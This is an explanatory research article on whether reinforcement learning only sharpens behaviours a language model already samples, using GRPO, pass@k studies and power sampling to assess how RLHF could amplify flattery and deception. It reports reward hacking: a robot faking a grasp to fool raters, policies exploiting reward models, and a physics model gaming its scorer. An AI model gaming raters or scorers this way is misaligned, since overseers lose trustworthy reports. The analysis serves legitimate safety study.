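# Reinforcement learning on language models as sharpening of behaviors the base model already samples, and what this implies for exploiting human raters

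## How reinforcement learning changes what a language model says

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgments of the model's answers, usually through a second model that predicts those judgments. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known result of a math problem or by running unit tests on code.

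Many experiments suggest that RL mostly raises the probability of answers the model could already produce, an effect researchers call sharpening, but this claim is disputed. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) cites findings that trained models can fall behind the models they started from when both get many attempts at a problem. It also cites studies in which long or carefully scaled RL appears to extend what a model can solve. The dispute arose over mathematics and programming, but it also bears on the worry that training on human approval will produce models that flatter or mislead people. If RL mainly sharpens, such answers could become common even if the model gave them only occasionally at first, as long as raters liked them.

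### Answers and their probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. RL researchers call π the policy.

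An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000. Because no exact wording is likely, it is more useful to add up the probabilities of all the answers that share a behavior. This total is the policy's propensity for that behavior. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will surely clear up their flu. The model could agree or correct the mistake in thousands of ways each. If the probabilities of all the agreeing answers add up to 0.01, the model agrees in about one sample out of a hundred.

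### One step of training

Policy-gradient methods, the kind of RL that developers most often use on language models, sample answers from the current policy, score them, and adjust the model's parameters θ along the average of

(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here R is the reward for answer y, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent answers. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that would make y more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if y scores above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scores below. The formula uses only sampled answers, so it has no information about a better answer that was never sampled. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that this plain version, which treats the whole answer as a single action, is enough for language models. In their experiments it beat the more elaborate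 algorithm then standard in RLHF by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They attribute this to pretraining and fine-tuning, which have already concentrated the probability on a few tokens at each step and so make the updates far less erratic than in RL that starts from random parameters.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it, with 16 answers per question, to train the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each answer's advantage, the number that multiplies the update toward that answer, is its reward minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The example below uses eight answers and a reward of 1 or 0.

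| Rewarded answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a rewarded answer | Advantage of an unrewarded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.463 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

(These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. Dividing by eight gives 2.65 and 0.58 for the rewarded answers.)

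If only one of eight responses succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 each when six succeed. The normalization therefore gives the most weight to responses that are both rare and rewarded, whether they are correct proofs or flattery that happened to please a rater.

Plyusov and colleagues point out that a group of samples has no effect on the policy when all its rewards are equal. They also calculate how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a rare kind of correct answer. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, and 1% of all its samples use an unusual correct method. By their formula, about 92% of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong answers but no instance of the unusual method. Training on these groups reinforces the common solutions, and the unusual one can become less likely even as total accuracy rises.

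### The optimum with a penalty for drift

Developers often add a penalty that holds the new policy near a reference policy, usually the one that training started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as: choose π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average under π of log(π / π₀), and it grows as the new policy moves away from the reference policy π₀. The constant β measures optimization pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts. (Many papers use the letter β for the penalty's own coefficient, which is the reciprocal.)

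The solution has a simple form. At the optimum, no transfer of probability from one answer to another can bring a gain, so the quantity r − (1/β) · log(π / π₀) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(β × reward). In the example of the flu, let agreeing answers start at 1% and let each earn one unit of reward more than a correction. With β = 1 their share rises to 2.7%, and with β = 5 it rises to 60%. An answer whose old probability is zero stays at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

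This last fact is only a weak limit by itself, because a language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability, so hardly any answer starts at exactly zero, and the exponential can lift very small probabilities. An answer that starts at one in a million reaches even odds once β times its reward lead is about 14. DeepSeek's penalty coefficient for R1-Zero, the first of its two reasoning models, was 0.001. In the notation above, that is a β of roughly 1,000, so a reward lead of 1 would multiply an answer's odds by exp(1,000), or about 10^434. (The match is loose, since GRPO normalizes its rewards and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps.) Some recent recipes, such as that of *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty. Sampling sets a much tighter limit, because real training weighs only the answers it draws, while the formula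 describes where training would end if it could weigh every possible answer.

### The exploration barrier

RL cannot reinforce a behavior that the policy never produces. Researchers knew about this exploration barrier long before they applied RL to language models. The standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player earns no points until the character has climbed down ladders, avoided a rolling skull and reached a key. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never completes that sequence, so nearly every attempt scores zero and training has almost no successes to reinforce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled human feedback up to deep neural networks, describes a milder case in the driving game *Enduro*. Random play seldom overtakes another car, so a conventional RL algorithm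 struggled to learn from the score. Learning from human feedback worked better because raters tended to favor any progress towards overtaking. People reward partial progress like this without being asked, which lowers the exploration barrier.

If reinforcement learning started from an untrained language model, the model would in practice never produce the behavior being rewarded. A policy that picks each of 100 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 produces any particular answer with a probability of about 10^-470. Even if there were 10^200 different ways to flatter someone in 100 tokens, the chance of producing one of them would be about 10^-270.

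Pretraining can make a behavior common enough for reinforcement learning to act on it from the start. If a model shows a behavior 1% of the time on the given prompts, a training step that samples 256 answers will include it 2.56 times on average, so its reward affects the policy from the first steps onward. If the probability is one in a million, the behavior appears about once every 3,900 steps. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that an answer with probability p takes 1/p samples on average to appear once. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run drew 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. At a constant probability, a one-in-a-million behavior would have appeared about five times in that run, and a one-in-a-billion behavior would most likely never have appeared.

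Sampling more answers per problem can help training find rare behaviors, but it takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on mathematics problems, which raised its average accuracy from 40.2% to 45.4% with eight answers per problem, 48.7% with 32, and 45.1% with 64. They reached 48.9% with only eight answers by adding a short hint to the prompt, such as the name of a theorem, which made otherwise rare approaches likely enough to sample. The probability of a behavior depends on both the model and the prompt, so a behavior that is negligible on one kind of prompt may be common on another.

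Even when a model already samples a behavior, RL may be slow to make it common. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyze, the size of an update to an option's score is proportional to the option's current probability, so rare options gain probability slowly at first. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) reported early evidence of this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They ran simulated RL on next-token distributions from a pretrained translation model, with a reward of 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten tokens the model initially ranked highest, and 0 for the rest. The target became the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. Choshen and colleagues concluded that RL was likely to help only where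 the pretrained model was already nearly right.

That conclusion was probably too strong. Choshen and colleagues simulated each distribution separately, but they note that a real network shares parameters across contexts, so an update in one context can shift probabilities in others. In their full-scale experiment, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. But *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that the same family of methods raised BLEU from 20.35 to 22.62 when the model had to adapt to a new domain, and to 24.53 with an average-reward baseline.

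How hard it is for RL to reinforce a rare behavior is a matter of degree, and it changes during training because each update changes the distribution from which the next answers are sampled. A behavior that appears in one in a million samples can become reachable if training first raises a more common behavior that resembles it or leads up to it, especially where raters reward the intermediate steps. Counts of samples from the starting model are therefore a good guide to what the first steps of RL will reinforce, but a weaker guide to what may appear after thousands of steps.

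### Where the scores come from

In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behavior and choose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learns to score behavior so that the difference between two clips' total scores predicts which one people choose. RL trains the policy on those scores while people continue to compare new clips. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

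Ahmadian and colleagues describe the three stages of the usual version for language models. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers, typically written by people. They then fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of answers. Finally, they run RL against the reward model, often with the penalty described above. No one has to read what the policy writes during this last stage. The policy trains on predicted approval, so it can gain from both raters' mistakes and the reward model's mistakes about raters.

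With verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers instead of human raters or a learned reward model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. The model's success rate on single attempts at the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It already solved nearly one attempt in six before training, so the rise is consistent with sharpening but does not prove it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale RL. The company used them for general tasks in its second model, R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because it had found that longer training with them could also lead to exploitation.

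Models trained on human feedback have exploited human raters since the method was introduced. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the work of Christiano's team, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and evaluators approved. The developers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

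The post gives no figures for how often this happened or how long it took to emerge, so the case is an anecdote, but it shows that the exploration barrier is not an absolute protection. Agents in this line of work start by acting randomly, with no pretraining on human behavior to supply tricks, and RL still led this one to win approval through the rater's error. The barrier was probably low here because a randomly moving hand will often pass between a camera and an object, and anything that looks closer to a grasp earns a little more approval. Fooling a person with a paragraph of text takes a much longer sequence of right choices, which a randomly initialized model would not stumble on.

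Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model on the assumption that a rater has a 10% chance of answering at random. Random errors favor no particular behavior, so they average out with more data. But the camera angle caused an error that always favored the same behavior, and more comparisons from that angle would only have reinforced the error in the reward model.

### The argument in three premises

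The argument that RLHF will strengthen flattery and deception can now be put in order.

1. RL on a language model mostly reweights answers that the policy already samples when RL begins.
2. That policy already samples flattering and misleading answers.
3. Raters, or the reward models that stand in for them, score such answers above honest ones often enough to give them a positive advantage on average.

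It follows that RL on this feedback will make flattering and misleading answers more frequent, without first having to discover them.

The reweighting claim is the most debated, but the conclusion depends on it less than one might expect, because RL would still amplify the flattery that was there from the start even if it could also reach entirely new answers. If RL only reweights existing answers, its effects are limited to behaviors the model already shows. Developers can then sample a model before training, measure how often it flatters or misleads, and have a fair list of what feedback might amplify. For practical purposes, that list would exclude an elaborate deception with a propensity of one in a billion. If RL can also reach new answers, the list is incomplete and the outlook is worse.

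The other two premises are empirical claims about quantities. Training can reinforce a behavior within the first few steps if the model samples it 1% of the time, but may not reach it for most of a run if the model samples it one time in a million. Under weak optimization pressure, flattery increases if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, even if raters don't prefer flattery every time. Shapira and colleagues derive this condition as a covariance between agreement and reward. When a judge errs only on some kinds of answers, the effect on training depends on exposure, which is how often the policy produces those kinds of answers multiplied by how often the judge then accepts them.

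We specify "when RL begins" because the literature uses "base" loosely. Strictly, a base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. The starting policy is the model at the first step of RL, which may be a base model or one that developers have already fine-tuned. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a base model, but R1 started from one that had first been trained on thousands of curated examples of conversational reasoning. Lee and colleagues call an instruction-tuned model a "base model", and Shapira and colleagues use "base policy" for any fixed reference policy that gives some probability to the answers under study. A starting policy may flatter because its pretraining text contains a lot of flattery, or because the example answers in fine-tuning were unusually agreeable. RL would amplify the habit equally in both cases, but a developer who wanted to remove it at the source would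 have to look in the pretraining text in the first case and the fine-tuning examples in the second.

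## Comparing base and trained reasoning models over many attempts

The main evidence for sharpening comes from experiments that give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and count the problems it solves at least once. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) set off the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each got one attempt, but fewer when each got hundreds.

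### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is average accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

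Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, because each problem then scores either zero or one. Yue and colleagues instead drew n answers, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers out of eight, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain no correct answer, so pass@4 is 0.79. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

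This estimator is unbiased, but it loses its advantage when k equals n. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so every problem again scores zero or one at the right-hand end, where the base model's lead is largest. AIME24, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, so a single problem solved or missed by chance moves the result by 3.3 points.

### The crossing curves

For mathematics, the team compared base models with versions trained with RL directly after pretraining. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers. The team added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B because of their strong AIME24 results. The benchmarks were grade-school word problems (GSM8K), MATH500, Minerva and competition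 mathematics (AIME24, AMC23 and an Olympiad set). In the programming and visual reasoning experiments, RL started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The temperature was 0.6, which favors the more probable tokens, and a top-p setting of 0.95 excluded the least probable ones. The team drew 128 answers per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23.

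The trained models led at k = 1 on all the mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO began with leads of nearly 30% on AIME24 and still fell behind. The programming and visual reasoning curves followed the same pattern.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossing as polarization, in which training pushes the success rate on some problems towards 100% and lowers it on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found this kind of shift in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Minerva. After RL, more problems had success rates near 100% or at zero, and fewer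 had rates of 10% or 20%.

A separate comparison in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), using two smaller Qwen models and 256 answers per problem, found that the curves for the base and RL-trained models converged. The base models already solved 97.2% and 95.8% of the MATH500 test problems at least once, which left almost no room on this test for RL to increase the number of problems solved.

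### Tracing the trained model's answers to the base model

Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved, because a base model could solve more problems in total and still miss many that its trained version solves. On AIME24, the trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved all of those and four more. On a subset of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the model it was trained from also solved 19 of them.

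The team also asked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token))

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean probability of an answer's tokens, so a low value means the model finds the answer likely. For two AIME24 problems, researchers sampled 16 answers each from the base and trained models. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. RL had apparently shifted probability towards answers the base model already found likely.

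This is good evidence about the style and general course of the answers, but it can't show that the base model would produce every decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability. That token raises the answer's perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the answer. The sample is also very small, with only two problems.

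Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written answers, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored higher than its base model across the whole pass@k curve. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer through a wrong argument, and this is more likely to happen at least once over many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models might therefore catch up with trained models over many attempts because their guesses are more varied.

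Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, for the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 problems with a success rate above zero but below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one correct chain. For the trained model, 23 of 25 did. For AIME24, the team first removed 12 problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a correct chain for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. They also point out that guesses almost never pass a full set of unit tests, and the curves crossed on programming problems too.

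The programming result is the strongest part of this reply, because the hand checks cover few problems and depend on what counts as correct. For example, one AIME24 chain that the team published as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The base model writes a sum of 2,024 as 1,924 and a subtraction of 905 as 805, and the errors cancel to give the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the chain.

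Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such cases explain much of the crossing. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. An eight-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

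The new measure still depends on the judge's accuracy, although Wen and colleagues checked a sample of the verdicts by hand. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of flawed chains, a model that produces 100 flawed chains with correct answers has a 63% chance of getting credit for at least one. A judge could also reject sound but untidy reasoning, which would probably penalize base models more because their answers are often badly formatted.

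Wen and colleagues also prove that a reward for correct final answers favors sound reasoning on average. If a sound chain reaches the right answer with probability s, an unsound chain does so with probability u, and a share q of chains are sound, the average reward is qs + (1 − q)u. A sound chain's expected reward exceeds this average by (1 − q)(s − u), which is positive whenever s is larger than u.

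The proof describes how RL moves probability between kinds of chains the model already samples. It is therefore consistent with the reweighting premise, even though the experiment challenges Yue's conclusion about coverage. The same algebra applies to any other feature associated with higher average reward, including flattery.

### How many attempts count as "already sampling"

A model can give an answer a positive probability and still be unlikely to produce it in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct argument, but they point out that base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run. Anyone claiming that a model "already samples" an answer therefore needs to state k, the prompt, the sampling settings and the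 token limit.

A success within that many attempts is more informative than a failure. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Rare answers were also harder to find in evaluation than in training, because Yue and colleagues evaluated at a temperature of 0.6 but sampled at 1.0 in their RL runs. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely.

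Rarity also matters less for a general habit than for the solution to a particular problem. RL can find a solution only when sampling answers to that problem, or perhaps to closely related ones. A habit such as agreeing with the user can appear on many prompts, so RL has chances to sample it throughout the run. A habit that appears in 0.1% of responses across all prompts would appear about 5,300 times in a run as large as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. RL's limited ability to find rare solutions to individual math problems therefore doesn't show that it would miss an equally rare form of flattery.

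*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that usual sample sizes are too small to establish most of the crossings reported at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. An answer that hits the limit usually counts as a failure, so the limit can also lower one model's score more than the other's. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, the crossing held up for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but was absent for two models with 7 billion.

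If the starting model no longer overtakes the trained model at large k, this weakens the claim that RL reduces the range of problems a model can solve. It has less bearing on the claim that RL rarely lets a model solve problems that the starting model fails in a given number of samples, because a trained model could match the starting model at large k and still solve almost no new problems.

### Models that already reason at length

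Most of Yue's comparisons started from base models, but developers also apply RL to models already trained to reason at length, through distillation or other methods. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, a preprint from October 2026, Yang (2026), a single independent researcher, compared twenty released RL models of this kind, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting policies. Yang sampled eight answers per problem on MATH-500, recent competition mathematics and two sets of physics problems.

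Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete. Leaving reach aside for a moment, pass@1 is the share of answers that finish, f, times the accuracy of the finished answers, a. The change then splits exactly into

finishing = (f_RL − f_start) · a_RL

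reliability = f_start · (a_RL − a_start)

To measure reach, Yang takes the RL model's pass@1 on problems where the starting policy finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, then subtracts the starting policy's pass@1 on problems where the RL model finished all eight and got every one wrong. Both figures are shares of the whole test set. The subtraction corrects for chance, since each model will seem to have some problems that only it can solve. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time, for example, will miss it in all eight samples about two times in three.

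At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this gap closed when the starting policies got more tokens. On problems selected because the RL models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% at that limit and the starting policies scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting policies scored 80%. For sixteen of the twenty models, the starting policy finished at least 93% of its physics answers at the limit used in training. These sixteen models gained an average of 3.2 points in physics from reliability and only 0.2 from finishing more answers.

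Reach averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set and never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem. Yang gave the starting policy 56 more attempts at each of 121 cases, and it solved 87. Another 22 no longer counted as wins for the RL model alone when both models answered again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three. Yang read the other 23 cases without resampling and accepted two. After these checks, five of the 144 cases (3.5%) still counted as wins for the RL model alone.

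ProRL v2 is a useful test because its developers trained it for 3,000 steps on data that included science, and the ProRL project claims that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. At its training limit of about 8,000 tokens, ProRL v2 finished 99% of its physics answers, compared with 45% for its starting policy. Its physics score rose by 17.8 points. Yang's formula attributes 20.3 points to finishing, −2.6 to reliability and none to reach. The reliability figure is negative partly because the newly finished problems are harder. A version of the formula that measures reliability only on problems both models finish gives 15.5 points for finishing and 2.3 for reliability.

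The zero for reach depends on a strict definition that counts a problem only if the starting policy finishes all eight answers. If problems that the starting policy never solved but sometimes left unfinished also counted, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the starting policies of ProRL v2 and two other models with tight token limits solved 37 of the 84 such problems that the RL models had solved. Some of the gain therefore came from fitting known reasoning into fewer tokens, but the rest could reflect a real expansion in what the models can solve.

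The 2.1-point ceiling is provisional for other reasons too. Yang selected the main physics set partly for problems that another untrained model could sometimes solve, which limits how much reach the set can show. On the harder physics set, which avoids this limit, two models trained with hints or partial solutions, QuestA and KnowRL, had 19 repeated wins on problems their starting policy always got wrong. Thirteen held up when a language model compared the answers with the reference solutions. Much of Yang's analysis of individual reasoning steps also relied on language models, though Yang checked a sample by hand and upheld ten new steps in the RL models' answers. Nine of the ten also appeared in the starting policies' samples.

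Yang's results extend the case for sharpening to models that already reason at length, and they show how a token limit can hide an ability the model already has. Yang also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics for up to 60 updates. Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not improve its results on other hard problems. In another version, Yang rewarded the model for setting up the physics correctly, and it learned to game the scorer instead. Even in a short run, a model can learn to exploit a flaw in a judge when the outputs that exploit it are close to what the model already writes.

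### Why coverage shrinks

Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Yue and colleagues tracked it while they trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They kept another 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
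|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in coverage came late in training. The first 150 steps raised test accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered coverage by 0.8 points, while the next 300 raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4. On MATH500, the model after 150 steps was slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 (97.2% against 96.2%). So the base model does not always lead at large k, and the size of its lead depends on how long training lasts.

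One cause is that small groups of samples miss rare correct answers, as in the earlier example of a policy that is right half the time and uses an unusual correct method in 1% of its samples. Plyusov and colleagues give the chance that a group produces an update without containing the unusual method as

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

where N is the group size, μ the probability of a correct answer and τ the probability of the unusual one. In this example, the result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for eight, 72% for 32 and 8% for 256. Very small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers and so leave the policy unchanged, while very large ones usually include the rare method. Groups of intermediate size, which developers can afford, carry the greatest risk.

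When a group of sampled answers misses the rare method, the update still changes that method's probability, because probabilities must add up to one and a gain for one answer has to come from others. In Plyusov's simplified model, suppose a policy uses a common correct method 49% of the time, a rare correct method 1% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. After one moderate-sized update on a group containing only the common method and wrong answers, the total probability of being right rises from 50% to about 62%, but the probability of the rare method falls from 1% to 0.97%. Each later update that misses the rare method tends to lower its probability further. The model's coverage may then no longer include problems it could solve only by that method.

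Plyusov and colleagues tested a remedy that gives less weight to groups in which most answers are correct. With groups of eight answers, Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on mathematics was 70.3% with the remedy and 64.1% with ordinary GRPO. At least part of the loss of coverage therefore comes from how the algorithm weights its samples, and developers can reduce it. They also found that coverage can fall in a maze task with only one correct path per maze, so competition between correct methods for the same problem cannot be the whole explanation. Updates on one problem presumably disturb the answers to others.

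*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the loss in boundary problems, which the base model rarely solves. Its theoretical model shows how RL can settle on a common wrong answer before sampling a rare correct one. Penalizing drift from the base model doesn't necessarily help. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the coverage.

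A fall in coverage is a net change, so it can hide gains on some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that, during training, the model began to solve some it had failed in all 256 attempts but stopped solving a larger number. Some of these gains may be luck. A model with a 0.2% success rate fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and could well succeed in another 256 attempts without any training. But when the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight initial samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Chance in selecting problems cannot easily explain that rise. The model still had to sample a correct answer before RL could reinforce it, so the result shows that training on rare successes can widen coverage, and that further training on easy problems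 can undo the gain.

The same process could affect training on human approval. If most answers that raters like are ordinary flattery, RL will reinforce flattery, and tactful corrections that raters would have liked just as much may become too rare to sample. An unusual form of manipulation could fade for the same reason, unless it appears early enough for raters to reward it.

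## Reasoning gains without training or without a correct reward

If RL mainly concentrates probability on answers a model already gives, other ways of concentrating it should produce similar gains. Researchers have tried sampling differently from the base model, training with rewards unrelated to correctness, and changing the model's behavior before RL. These interventions test sharpening more directly than pass@k curves, which only compare a model before and after training.

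### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the base model's parameters alone and changed how they drew answers from it. They sampled each whole answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y | x)^α

where p is the base model's probability and α is greater than one. If one answer is twice as probable as another, setting α to 4 makes it 16 times as probable. RL with a drift penalty leads to the same form if the reward is the model's own log-probability. The optimum given earlier, p · exp(β · reward), then becomes p^(1 + β), so α = 1 + β. Because a larger β here means a weaker penalty, weakening the penalty sharpens the model more. No correct answers enter the procedure, so any gain has to come from the base model.

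Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model, but the result is different because it raises each next-token distribution to a power separately. Suppose a model can start a solution by factoring or by expanding. Factoring leads to one answer, with probability 0.4, and expanding leads to two answers, with probability 0.3 each.

| Answer | Base model | Each token raised to the power 4 | Whole answers raised to the power 4 |
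|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 40% | 16.5% | 61.2% |
| Expanding, first answer | 30% | 41.8% | 19.4% |
| Expanding, second answer | 30% | 41.8% | 19.4% |

Low-temperature sampling favors expanding at the first token, because the answers that start that way have a combined probability of 0.6, against 0.4 for factoring. Power sampling favors factoring because it compares the probabilities of individual finished answers. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, because a wrong early step can have many continuations that are each unlikely but have a high combined probability.

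Calculating the power distribution exactly would mean adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs the ratio between two answers' probabilities. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

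min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)])

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new text when the old one is in place. The q terms correct for the model's tendency to propose some texts more often than others. After ten proposals the model adds another block, up to a total of 16.

The table compares this method, with α = 4, with GRPO training on MATH problems. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

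| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
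| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

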